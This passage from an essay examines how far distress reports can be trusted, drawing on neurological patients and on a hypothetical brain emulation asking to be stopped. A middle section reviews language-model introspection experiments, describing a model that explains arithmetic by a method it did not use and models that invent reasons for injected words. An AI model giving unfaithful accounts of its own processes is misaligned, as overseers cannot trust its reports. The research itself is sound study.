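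Griffith and Kind doubt that anyone has shown the patients are in pain at all. Schilder and Stengel asked their patient "Did that hurt?", a leading question. She said that it did, but that she didn't know what it was and perhaps her heart hurt. Two patients in a later series of theirs remembered that someone had inflicted pain on them but said they had not felt it. In a 1948 report, two others kept denying that a pinprick hurt even when it drew blood. Most of the patients also had difficulty understanding or producing language, so their descriptions of an unfamiliar experience are hard to interpret.

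Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, accept that the cases are few and ambiguous, but reply that some of the patients had no language problem and still called the experience pain. Patients who never called it pain may have had a different condition, a simple loss of pain. People whose pain has changed will naturally struggle to describe it, and patients on morphine often say something similar, that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them.

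Part of this dispute is about what the word "pain" means. If pain must be unpleasant by definition, then asymbolic patients cannot have it. Duval and Klein suggest that pain may be more like a biological species, whose members usually share certain features but need not have all of them. Just as a person without kidneys is still human, a pain that doesn't hurt in the usual way might still be a pain.

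The dispute matters less for judging distress. On Grahek's reading the patients feel nothing unpleasant, and on Griffith and Kind's they may not be in pain at all. Klein's reading leaves more room for doubt, because the pain could be as bad as anyone else's even though the patients no longer care about it. But they said that it didn't bother them, let it continue and stayed cheerful, and it would be odd to call that suffering. Their indifference should still worry anyone who relies on their consent. A patient who holds out her other hand to the needle is not making an informed choice to be hurt, and an emulation that had lost all concern for itself might agree just as readily to be deleted.

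A person who is indifferent to pain can still be distressed. In 1905 the psychiatrist Gabriel Revault d'Allonnes described Alexandrine, who did not respond to pinpricks over most of her body. She was greatly distressed because, she said, she no longer had any feelings for her husband or child. Yet her heart beat faster when she expected a visit from her son, so she may have had more feeling than she could detect.

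A scan also cannot settle who is indifferent to pain. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) found that a person with damage to the insula on both sides and to two other regions that researchers link to the unpleasantness of pain still experienced pain emotionally. A fault in an emulation's insula would therefore not show that its complaints of pain were empty.

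### Calls for help during seizures

Some epileptic seizures reverse the pattern of asymbolia. Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues (2020), in *Pain behavior without pain sensation*, describe four patients who behaved during seizures as if in pain but reported no pain.

Between 12% and 39% of people with temporal lobe epilepsy produce seemingly automatic speech during seizures, usually when the seizure starts on the side of the brain that is not dominant for language. The Victorian neurologist John Hughlings Jackson thought that the left half of the brain uses words both deliberately and automatically, and the right half only automatically. A seizure on the right might therefore overexcite this automatic speech, or stop the right half from restraining the left.

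Asadi-Pooya, Asadollahi and colleagues (2016), in *Ictal verbal help-seeking*, searched 12 years of records from a hospital unit that films seizures while recording brain activity. Of 5,133 patients, 12 had called out "help" during an attack. Nine had epilepsy, which arose in the right temporal lobe in six. The other three had attacks with a psychological cause. Staff may not have recorded every such call, so the true number is probably higher.

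The researchers could not tell whether the patients wanted help or were only saying the word. They lean towards the second view because the patients with epilepsy called out an average of 17 seconds after the seizure began. A call prompted by fear at the onset should have come sooner, while the patients were still conscious. This argument is weak because a frightened person may take 17 seconds to call out, and some seizures leave the person responsive throughout.

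*Ictal fear of death with preserved context dependent speech and postictal amnesia* (Saouda et al., 2026) describes one such patient, a blind 27-year-old man filmed during four seizures. He screamed that he was about to die and begged people to hold him so that he would live. He spoke Urdu or English to his mother, who knows both, and only English to the staff. His sister had died, and he asked his mother whether she wanted to lose him as she had lost her daughter. In one seizure he began speaking about 38 seconds after the first electrical signs, more than twice Asadi-Pooya's average, yet he hugged his mother and then switched to English to ask a nurse to hold him.

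Afterwards he remembered nothing, and the recording astonished him. But he was probably terrified during the seizures. He chose the right language for a nurse who had just walked in, which he would not have done if the seizure were replaying a script. Once, his mother declined to hold him because the doctors needed to see him on camera, and he became more distressed. His pleas were much the same in all four seizures, but a man with the same terror each time would also say much the same things. His amnesia is not evidence against terror, because a person can feel something and later forget its cause or the whole episode. For the same reason, if he had said the next day that he had not been afraid, his denial would not have been evidence either.

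The man's belief that he would die unless someone held him was false, so his plea was a poor guide to what would save him. Holding him would still have been an easy way to comfort him.

### One phrase for everything

People with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, sometimes keep only one word or phrase and use it to answer everything. Leborgne, a patient Paul Broca described in 1861, said "tan". Hughlings Jackson gave the example of a man injured in a brawl whose remaining phrase was "I want protection", which a stranger who heard it once would take for a plea.

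Clinicians recognise a fixed phrase by its repetition. If a man gives the same answer when they ask about his breakfast, his name and the weather, his words are not an answer to any of these questions. This check does not rely on the patient's account of his own mind, so it is more reliable than the evidence about C.B. or the asymbolic patients, but it establishes much less. The phrase is not evidence that he wants protection or that he is content. His tone, face and gestures may still express what he means, and he may be able to point or nod to answer simple questions. Leborgne became angry when people failed to understand him.

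Jackson suspected that these phrases were what the patient had been about to say when the damage occurred. On that view, the man's words began as a real plea, and he kept repeating them after the danger had passed. An emulation that answered every question with "switch me off" might be in a similar condition. If so, its operators should stop treating the sentence as a request and find another way for it to make one.

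### No distress, or none shown

To show that someone was not distressed, an observer needs a report from a person who was alert at the time, remembers it and can describe other feelings accurately, and the person's behaviour has to fit the report. C.B. comes closest to meeting these conditions, for the beginning of his outbursts. Berthier's patients come fairly close for pinpricks and shocks, apart from the doubts about their language. Even these findings cover only one feeling at one moment. C.B., for example, was deeply embarrassed while he cried.

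There is less evidence in the other cases. Nobody knows what most of the patients who called for help were feeling, and a fixed phrase is not evidence either way. Saouda's patient, and many of those in Olney's laboratory, probably felt what they expressed. No one has counted how often each of these situations occurs, but the published cases rarely include good evidence that a patient was not distressed. Much more often, there is only a lack of evidence that the patient was. Treating that lack as evidence of no distress would mean ignoring some people who are terrified.

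A fault confined to the part of an emulation that drives its voice or simulated face could make it sob without sadness. Its operators would lack some of the signs doctors use, because its heart rate would be missing or artificial. But they could question it by text during an outburst, mixing in neutral questions to check that it was alert. They could also save its state halfway through, correct the suspected fault in a copy, and ask the copy what the first half had been like. Unlike Saouda's patient, the copy would remember the outburst. If it kept saying, however they phrased the question, that it had been sobbing and had felt nothing, the operators would have better evidence than anyone had about C.B. They would still have to ask separately about the end of a long outburst.

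## Language models whose reports are checked against their internal states

C.B.'s doctors could compare his denial of sadness only with his other answers and his behaviour. Gazzaniga and the doctors in Paris came closer to an independent check, because they knew what had caused each feeling, but still had to ask V.P. and the woman with the electrode what they felt.

Researchers can more directly check the reports of a large language model, a program that learns to continue text from a huge amount of human writing. They can read every number inside it, add a state whose content they know, and run the same conversation with and without that state. If the model describes the state only when it has been added, the description depends on the state.

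### Three conditions for a report that tracks a state

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out three conditions for a report to track a state. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state, so that the speaker would have said something different if the state had been different. And the speaker must not have worked it out by reading its own earlier output.

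A self-report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. A model may correctly call itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it learned to say so in training, and it would say so whatever was happening inside it. Similarly, a stroke patient who says her arm is paralysed only because her doctor told her might keep saying so after it recovered.

The condition about earlier output excludes a different case, in which a model infers its state from its own text. If experimenters push a model towards one topic, it may report an obsession after a few sentences because its text keeps returning to that topic. The report is true and depends on the push, but anyone reading the transcript could have made it. Similarly, a person might conclude that he must be sad because he is sobbing.

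Lindsey's fourth condition is that the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not just turn the state into words. He tested this only indirectly.

### Adding a concept to a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey asked the model to tell him about bread and recorded its activations just before it replied. He did the same with many other words and subtracted their average, which removed whatever the prompts had in common:

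$$v = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}$$

He then started a new conversation and added the pattern at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations the model would otherwise have had, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The text the model reads stays the same. Lindsey calls this method concept injection.

In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and identified the thought on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected it at the best strength, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one.

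Lindsey counted a success only if the model said it had noticed something before it named the concept. At that point it had written nothing about the concept, so it could not have learned of the injection from its own output. To check whether an injection simply makes a model say yes, he also injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

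The successes therefore meet all three conditions, but the model missed most of the injections. Suppose that half of the trials contain an injection and the model answers yes only when it succeeds. A yes would then almost always be right, while a no would be wrong in

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5} \approx 44\%$$

of cases. A model's claim to have noticed something can be good evidence even when its denials are worth very little.

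Opus 4.1 did worse when Lindsey did not explain the set-up and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, which is closer to what a doctor would ask. It said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and in 42% with one, but only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had recognised what was happening.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote a random word into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If he had added the word's pattern to its activations before that point, it more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it, as people do after someone secretly swaps the photograph they chose. The model's answer drew on its earlier state, which Lindsey had altered, so its claim to have meant the word was false. Operators who edit an emulation's past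 states may also change what it sincerely believes it wanted.

### How a model said it had added two numbers

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

The researchers had traced the calculation inside the model and found something different. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. The last-digit path affects the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the path for 9 plus 9 in another text that needed the same step, the last digit of the answer changed from 5 to 8.

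Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but learned to do them separately, by finding its own method. If so, it would probably describe carrying the 1 whatever method it had used, so its explanation would be inaccurate and would not depend on how it had calculated.

The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and it can introduce errors. The model could carry the 1 along a path that the method missed, but nothing suggests that it does.

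### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download, Qwen and Llama. At the best layer, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, counting only coherent answers. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, but Qwen had only 30 such trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

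The models named the right concept far less often, in at most 14% of trials for Qwen and 13% for Llama. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it was "apple" three times out of four. Its mistakes were unrelated to the injected concept, whereas partial recognition should have produced related ones, such as "toast" for bread.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without knowing its content. They think the models name the right concept mostly because a model with the bread pattern in its activations tends to talk about bread, whether or not it detects a disturbance. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, Qwen detected it about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less for injections at the later layers. V.P. was in a similar position when she knew she was frightened but not why.

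*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this view. The researchers stopped the injection before the model wrote anything, yet enough information remained to pick out the injected concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a disturbance can leave traces that the model never recognises as its own state.

Their control questions gave more worrying results. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself. Even at a layer and strength where its answers about itself stood out, injections led it to agree in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the original question more often than to any of these, so it probably has some real ability to detect injections. But a disturbed system can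 agree with a false suggestion about its own body. Doctors who ask a damaged patient "Did that hurt?", as Schilder and Stengel did, run a similar risk of getting a false yes.

Some of the denials were also misleading. In trials where the model coherently said no, Lederman and Mahowald looked at which answer it favoured at each layer. The odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, then fell in the last layers. Injections did not raise the odds of "yes" for ordinary questions whose answer was no. The model resembles the paralysed patients whose reaction times suggest that they register a deficit they deny, except that the researchers could see where in the model the signal was lost.

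### Injected thoughts and odd instructions

A model that reports "I detect an injected thought" might be detecting only that something is strange. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials with no injection, where the prompt instead described the model as obsessed with some concept and everything it wanted to say as related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often classified these trials as injections too.

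The models did no better when Singh and colleagues gave them a separate answer option for trials in which the prompt had manipulated them. Llama tended to choose "injection" whatever had happened, and Qwen tended to choose "nothing". Singh and colleagues could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey studied, because nobody outside Anthropic can run this kind of test on it.

This is strong evidence that these models do not detect whether someone has altered their activations, but weaker evidence that their reports are unrelated to their internal states. An instruction to be obsessed with poetry also changes a model's internal states, so "something unusual is happening to me" might be true whether the model was given that instruction or had its activations altered. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states correctly and still be wrong about where they came from.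 Their result is a reason to require separate evidence for "something is wrong with me" and "you did this to me".

Training strongly affects how these models report. Lindsey found that models trained only to continue text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, gave many false alarms and showed no real ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that detection was strongest when the model was playing its trained role as an assistant. It cites Rivera and Africa, who used a small amount of extra training to teach models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy. These models named 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training, with no false alarms. So a model that rarely reports a disturbance may have the information but lack training in reporting it. Training could presumably also teach a model to deny a state it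 registers.

### The part of a model's state that it can put into words

A model's reports can also differ from its internal states because the model may use information that it cannot easily talk about. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, looked for the internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the pattern that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They use the name "J-space" for the part of the model's state that a few of these patterns can describe.

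When the researchers extracted a concept's pattern from Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Lindsey had done, only 6–7% of the pattern's variance was in the J-space. But this small part affected what the model said far more than the rest did. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and then swapped its choice for another. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, adjusted to the same size.

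They also gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a question about the passage. When asked, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. Without the change, it had named Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence had been inserted. The results were much the same for seven other passages.

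The answer "French" depended on an internal state, not on the model's earlier output. It was false because the researchers had changed the information the model used for answering but left the information it used for writing correct. The split-brain patient P.S. also gave a wrong reason aloud while his left hand pointed to the right picture, so in both cases the behaviour was a better guide than the words.

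Sometimes a model puts information it is using into reportable form only when someone asks about it. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no number for the width appeared in its J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the number appeared there and Claude answered correctly.

The J-space is only an approximation. The basic method finds only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, so these figures may underestimate the reportable part of the state.

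### Tracking a state without feeling it

A smoke alarm roughly meets the three conditions because it is usually right, its signal depends on the smoke, and that signal does not depend on the alarm's own sound. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside it passes some threshold. A report can therefore track a state without anyone feeling anything. Failing the test does not show that feeling is absent either, since a person who cannot speak still has feelings.

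When Lindsey injected patterns for "shutdown" and "appreciation", Opus 4.1 claimed to be having an emotional response. He notes that his experiment could not show whether these claims had any basis in the model's state, and that the model may have made up everything beyond detecting the pattern and naming its concept. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the J-space is related to experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of their work, concludes that it shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them. On some theories of consciousness, representing its own states is enough to make a system conscious. Anyone who accepts such a theory would give these results more weight, but would first need evidence for Lindsey's fourth condition.

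The percentages are also weak evidence of how well an emulation would report its states. Its reports would come from the copied person's own connections between feeling and speech, not from training on other people's writing, so they might be much better or much worse than Opus 4.1's.

The test could still be useful for an emulation, because changing a state and seeing whether the answer changes does not require the speaker to be a language model. But it would be hard for researchers to know which state they had changed. Lindsey could find a pattern for "bread" by asking the model about bread, and even then he could not be sure that the pattern meant nothing else to the model. A pattern that researchers recorded while an emulation talked about pain might be the pattern for talking about pain, rather than for pain itself. Adding it could then make the emulation say that it hurt without causing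 it any pain.

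## An emulation that says it is dead: a worked example

Imagine that a volunteer agrees to a scan that will destroy her brain. Operators build an emulation from the images and run it without a body, real or simulated, so it can only read and write messages. On the second day it writes that it is dead, that it has no heart, and that it wants this to stop.

If a patient said this, a doctor would suspect the Cotard delusion, and the operators can make many of the checks a doctor would make. But they cannot begin by assuming that the statement is false.

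### How the emulation differs from a patient

The emulation really has no heart, so it isn't deluded when it says so, as a patient would be. An emulation that reported a steady pulse would be more like Mrs M., who said she could use both hands. The brain it was copied from has also died. Linssen and Lemmens (2016) note in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* that the most feasible way to copy a person at present is to slice up the brain and scan it.

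People disagree about whether the volunteer died with her brain. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving brains or bodies in the hope of later revival. Their views ranged from thinking an emulation could be a genuine revival, with continuous experience, to thinking it could not. *Replication Ethics* (2017) argues that even a conscious emulation would not necessarily be the same person as the one whose brain it copies. So "I am dead" might mean that the volunteer's body died, which is true, or that the volunteer did, which is disputed. It might also mean that nobody exists to write the message. That is false if the emulation is conscious. If it isn't, the message doesn't express anyone's belief.

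The statement may be the volunteer's own opinion. One respondent in the survey remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would remain enthusiastic. By the same reasoning, a faithful emulation of a sceptic would say that the original was dead, and the statement would be a sign that the emulation was accurate. The operators can check this only if they asked the volunteer for their view before the scan.

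Even the belief that one cannot die is less absurd in an emulation than in a human patient. Mademoiselle X was wrong to think that only fire could end her existence, but Linssen and Lemmens point out that an emulation dies only if it stops irreversibly, for example because its data are lost. If operators restore a backup, the person loses only the time since that backup. An emulation whose operators kept backups could reasonably fear that it would wake up again after being stopped.

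The emulation's faults also need not resemble any human syndrome. Doctors learn to recognise the effects of strokes because strokes often damage the same regions, but an emulation's faults depend on its builders' decisions. For instance, a computer runs an emulation in short time steps. If the steps are too long, neurons fire together when they should not, but halving their length roughly doubles the computation needed. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that cheap emulations might develop mental disorders "not found in nature". The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, raise the possibility of "alien harms", which humans cannot undergo or even imagine. An emulation in such a state could describe it only in the volunteer's vocabulary, and "I am dead" might be the closest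 description she had.

Several faults could also occur together. A doctor who distrusts what a stroke patient says about her arm can often still rely on what she says about the date. But an emulation might have faults in its mood, memory and speech, so one fault could distort the answer to a question meant to detect another. Linssen and Koene add that errors too small to notice individually may have large effects in combination.

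Unlike a doctor, the operators can read and change everything inside the emulation, save its state and run the same hour again. This helps them find a fault, but it also makes the emulation unusually dependent on them. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) starts from a definition on which someone is vulnerable to another person who alone can supply something they need and is free to withhold it. The emulation's whole existence depends on its operators in this way. C, the Broadmoor patient who refused an amputation, had a solicitor and a body that could keep working without the hospital. The emulation has only its operators, who could adjust it until it stopped complaining. Bradley and Saad warn that developers would have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which they could do without preventing the suffering itself.

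Experiments on copies may also harm the copies. According to the biostasis survey, some supporters of emulation think that a copy becomes a separate person as soon as it branches off, and that ending it is a death. If they are right, each test copy is another person who may ask to be stopped, so the operators should start with the checks that need no copies.

### Comparing the emulation with the volunteer

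Before any of these checks, the operators need to know what the volunteer was like. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as the match between an emulation's results and the original person's on a wide set of tests, including memory, planning, language, personality and the recall of personal events. By this definition, an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends that the first volunteers have no mental disorder or brain injury. With such a volunteer, the operators would have more reason to attribute new symptoms to the copying.

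Linssen and Koene call a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. Most of the tests they list measure skills, and an emulation could pass them while miserable, as Sabolek's patient did while his electrodes were making him depressed. They also expect that losing a biological body would by itself change a person's needs, desires and goals, so they suggest testing as soon as possible after the upload, before such changes accumulate. If the volunteer loved life and her emulation wants to stop, a fault may be responsible, or the emulation may be reacting as the volunteer herself would have to being without a body.

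### Signs other than words

LU, a woman with severe epilepsy after a viral brain infection, insisted that she had died two weeks earlier, at about the time she came into hospital. Mind Hacks' *On testing the dead* (2006) quotes the researchers who examined her. They found her tearful and extremely distressed as she said this, and her tears were good evidence that the distress was real.

The bodiless emulation cannot cry, but it may still have the neurons that would have made the volunteer cry. Linssen and Lemmens think a model could include the spinal cord and even the nerves that lead to the muscles, whose signals are simple and well understood. If the operators include these nerves and those of the face, they could read the commands the emulation sends to a face it does not have. They could also watch what it chooses to do, such as reading, answering messages from the volunteer's friends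 or continuing to ask for a pause.

If the emulation's motor commands would have produced sobbing, and it has dropped everything the volunteer enjoyed, it is probably distressed, whatever it means by "dead". If it is curious about its situation and writes to its friends, its claim to be dead may be only an opinion about survival.

Signs of distress could mislead the operators, and so could their absence. C.B., the landscaper who cried at jokes, shows that a fault can cause sobbing that doesn't begin with sadness. But the operators should give more weight to signs of distress than to their absence. An emulation without the right neuromodulators might send few commands to the face it no longer has, however bad it felt, and nobody knows how a harm outside human experience would show itself.

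### The same question about someone else

Marcel's group got some stroke patients to recognise their paralysis by asking them about the examiner rather than themselves. The operators could similarly tell the emulation about another one, made by the same kind of scan and also running without a body, and ask whether that one is dead, whether it could be unhappy, and what its operators should do if it asked to be stopped.

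If the emulation says the other emulation is dead too, it probably has a general view about what scanning does to people. If it says that only it is dead, the belief does not come from a general view, and the operators should look for a fault or a feeling behind it. They could also ask whether a person with an artificial heart is alive. If the emulation says yes but still treats its own missing heart as proof of death, it does not believe the general rule that anyone without a natural heart is dead.

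The question of what the other operators should do is more directly relevant to the request. If the emulation recommends giving the other emulation a body before deleting it, then it understands that option, and its operators can ask why it does not want the same for itself. It might reply that it knows how bad its own state is and can only guess about the other's, which is a good reason. Or it might say that it deserves to suffer, as many of Cotard's patients did.

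This check fails if the fault affects how the emulation thinks about everyone. Some patients with anosognosia also said that another paralysed patient was moving. The operators could test for this by asking the emulation whether the person typing the questions is alive. If it says no, its answer about the other emulation is not evidence of a considered opinion. The operators should also include control questions, in case the wording suggests the answers.

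### Supplying the missing body signals

Nobody gave the Cotard patients described earlier new signals from the body to see whether they changed their minds. The emulation's operators could try this with the emulation, as a kind of temporary restoration.

There are two reasons to try giving the emulation a body. On Gerrans's account of the self, an emulation without one might come to think it does not exist even if every constant in it were correct. Linssen and Lemmens argue from anatomy that an uploaded person would still need a body, because the brain regions that handle the senses and movement are too closely connected to the rest for thought to do without them. The operators could provide a body by routing the emulation's signals to a robot or a simulated body. People adapt to this quickly. When someone steers a robot while seeing through its camera, and an experimenter dangles the robot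 over a cliff, the person's skin responds as if they were in danger themselves.

Linssen and Lemmens focus mainly on sensing and moving in the world. They consider the body's work of feeding and protecting the brain superfluous after uploading. But if Gerrans is right, losing the brain's signals about that work matters most, so a simulated body with good eyes and hands but no heartbeat might not help.

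The operators would also need a comparison like the one the Paris doctors used. With the emulation's agreement, they could sometimes connect the heartbeat without announcing it and sometimes announce it without connecting it. If the emulation feels better only when the heartbeat is connected, the signal is helping, but if it feels better whenever they announce one, their attention or its own hope may be helping.

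If it stops saying it is dead and is no longer distressed, that would suggest that the missing signals caused both, although its earlier distress would be no less real. If it stops saying it is dead but still wants to be stopped, the wish has another source and needs separate attention, as Graham's did. If it feels better but still says that the volunteer is dead, it may simply hold that opinion.

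If nothing changes, the operators have learned less than it seems, because the signals may have been bad. Linssen and Lemmens report that delays and mismatches between what people see and feel destroy the sense of being present in an artificial body. The belief may have a second cause that a heartbeat would not remove. This could be a failure to evaluate ideas, which *Cotard Syndrome in Neurological and Psychiatric Patients* lists among the possible mechanisms. It could also be the self-blame in Young's account, which McKay and Cipolotti discuss in connection with LU in *Attributional style in a case of Cotard delusion*.

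An improvement can also mislead the operators. A slow, steady heartbeat might calm an emulation whose distress had nothing to do with its heart. Linssen and Lemmens cite experiments in which people took on the character suggested by their virtual body's appearance, so a cheerful-looking body might change what the emulation says about its mood. A body that is hard to control might make it feel trapped. And if the emulation concludes that it has a real heart, the operators have replaced a true belief with a false one. They should tell it what they have done before asking again whether it wants to stop.

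### Comparing the report with the internal state

The operators still have to check whether the statement depends on anything like distress inside the emulation. Before trying anything like concept injection, they would have to work out which of its states amount to distress.

The best guide would be recordings of the volunteer's brain while she was calm, sad and frightened. The operators could look for similar activity in the emulation and see whether it rises when the emulation says it is dead. They could also run a copy from the same saved state, reduce that activity and see whether the copy still says it is dead. Linssen and Koene list many ways to compare the activity of networks, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they fire together. But they say nobody can yet generally read the meaning of this activity, so the comparison may show that something is abnormal without showing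 what it is like for the emulation.

A simpler experiment would test directly for one fault, false synchrony. The operators would run the same hour several times with long time steps and several times with short ones, because any small change could lead the emulation to write something different. If it wrote that it was dead in nearly every run with long steps and in none with short ones, false synchrony would be the likely cause, and the statement would count as fault-generated. But the long steps might have caused real terror as well as the words, so the operators would have to examine the other signs of distress separately.

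If the statement persists whatever they do to the supposed distress activity, it may be an opinion, a fault may be forcing it, or it may depend on a kind of distress that the recordings did not include. Bradley and Saad object to a proposal to monitor an emulation for states that correspond to suffering in humans. They argue that an emulation in training could spend much of its time outside the normal range of human brain states, where the correspondence would be unreliable.

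### What the findings do to the probability of distress

The operators have to combine these findings, which is easy to do badly. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

Suppose that, before the emulation says anything, the operators think there is a 30% chance that it is distressed. Suppose also that half of distressed emulations would say they were dead and wanted to stop, and so would 20% of those that were not distressed. After the statement, the probability of distress is

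$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 52\%$$

Out of 100 such emulations, 15 of the 30 distressed ones would make the statement, and so would 14 of the other 70.

Now suppose that the operators find a fault that forces any emulation with it to make the statement, whether or not the emulation is distressed. The fault removes the statement's value as evidence, but it doesn't show that the emulation is fine. If the fault is equally common in distressed and undistressed emulations, the probability of distress returns to 30%, where it was before the emulation wrote anything.

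Some faults would themselves be evidence of distress, for instance because they also disturb the circuits that produce fear. Suppose 40% of distressed emulations have such a fault and only 10% of the others do. Finding it then raises the probability of distress to 63%, higher than when the operators took the statement at face value.

The same reasoning applies when an emulation reports that it feels well. Suppose the probability that it is distressed also starts at 30%. If 10% of distressed emulations and 80% of the others would report this, the probability falls to 5%. But if a fault forces the emulation to say it feels well, as a stroke can make a patient deny paralysis, the probability stays at 30%.

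| What the operators learn | Distressed emulations it fits (of 30) | Other emulations it fits (of 70) | Probability of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| It says it is dead and wants to stop | 15 | 14 | 52% |
| A fault found in 10% of both groups forces it to say so | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| A fault found in 40% of the distressed and 10% of the others forces it to say so | 12 | 7 | 63% |
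| It says it feels well | 3 | 56 | 5% |
| A fault found in 10% of both groups forces it to say it feels well | 3 | 7 | 30% |

Usually the operators will only suspect a fault. If they think there is a 25% chance that something is forcing the reassurance, the probability of distress is about 14%, nearly three times what it would be if they trusted the emulation completely.

They could also count the same evidence twice. If the emulation repeats on Tuesday what it said on Monday and they treat this as new evidence of equal strength, they will reach 73%. But a settled opinion or a fault would make it repeat itself whether or not it was distressed, so the figure should stay close to 52%. The emulation's commands to sob are better additional evidence, unless the same fault is producing both the commands and the words.

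These figures assume that the emulation can feel. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that an emulation is conscious and has interests that matter morally at 50% or more. At 50%, the 52% would fall to 26%, assuming an emulation without feelings would be equally likely to make the statement. Their estimate is for an emulation that eventually thinks as well as a healthy adult, so the chance might be lower for a badly damaged one.

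### The objection that nobody can validate the checks

A sceptic could object that all four checks come from patients and that nobody can validate them on an emulation. Researchers validate a test by using it on cases whose answer they already know. Doctors knew that BM's arm was paralysed, but no one knows independently whether any emulation is distressed. Linssen and Koene suggest looking at whether tests that are supposed to measure the same thing agree. Agreement would not be enough here, because one fault could affect the emulation's words, choices and commands to the face, and all the tests would then give the same wrong answer.

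The objection is a good reason not to trust any exact figure, including those in the table. But partial validation is possible. Before the scan, the researchers could show the volunteer sad film clips and record her reactions. Later, with the emulation's agreement, they could show it the same clips. If its reports, facial commands and brain activity changed as hers had, the tests would have worked for mild sadness in this emulation. They might still fail for terror, or for a state she had never been in, and they would not prove that the emulation felt anything. People also lack proof that others feel pain, and infer it from how similar others are to themselves. The emulation is less similar, so the inference is weaker.

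The objection also counts against reassuring results. If the tests cannot show that an emulation is distressed, they cannot show that it is content either, so the operators are left with their starting estimate. If that was 30%, they have no grounds for carrying on as before.

### What follows for the request

The operators should first ask what "this" means. The emulation may want to end the silence, the questions or the lack of a body, which would not require ending its existence. If it wants a pause, they should grant one at once.

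If the emulation asks to be permanently deleted, the authority of its request depends on its reasons. If it says that it is already dead and so has nothing to lose, the request would have little authority, because that belief would be driving the decision, as a similar belief did for the young man who thought a ghost did not need insulin. If it says that the volunteer died, that it is a copy of her, and that it does not want to live without a body, it shows that it appreciates its situation. It may be wrong to think that the volunteer did not survive, but many thoughtful people share that view, and it is right that it has no body.

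The operators should still give it a body before acting on the request, because they can change what it objects to. If it has had a working body for several months, knows what it is and still asks to be deleted, they would need a strong reason to refuse, especially if the volunteer had said before the scan that she would not want such a life. If she had said she would want it, they should look harder for a fault, although people change their minds about situations they only imagined.

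Deletion would also have to cover the backups. Linssen and Koene describe a suffering emulation that asks its operator to end the simulation and destroy every backup, and compare this to euthanasia. Deleting the running copy and later restarting a backup would not grant that request. But a saved state is the only way to undo a mistaken deletion. Operators who are in doubt should pause the emulation, keep one saved state, and restart it only to repair the emulation or ask it again.

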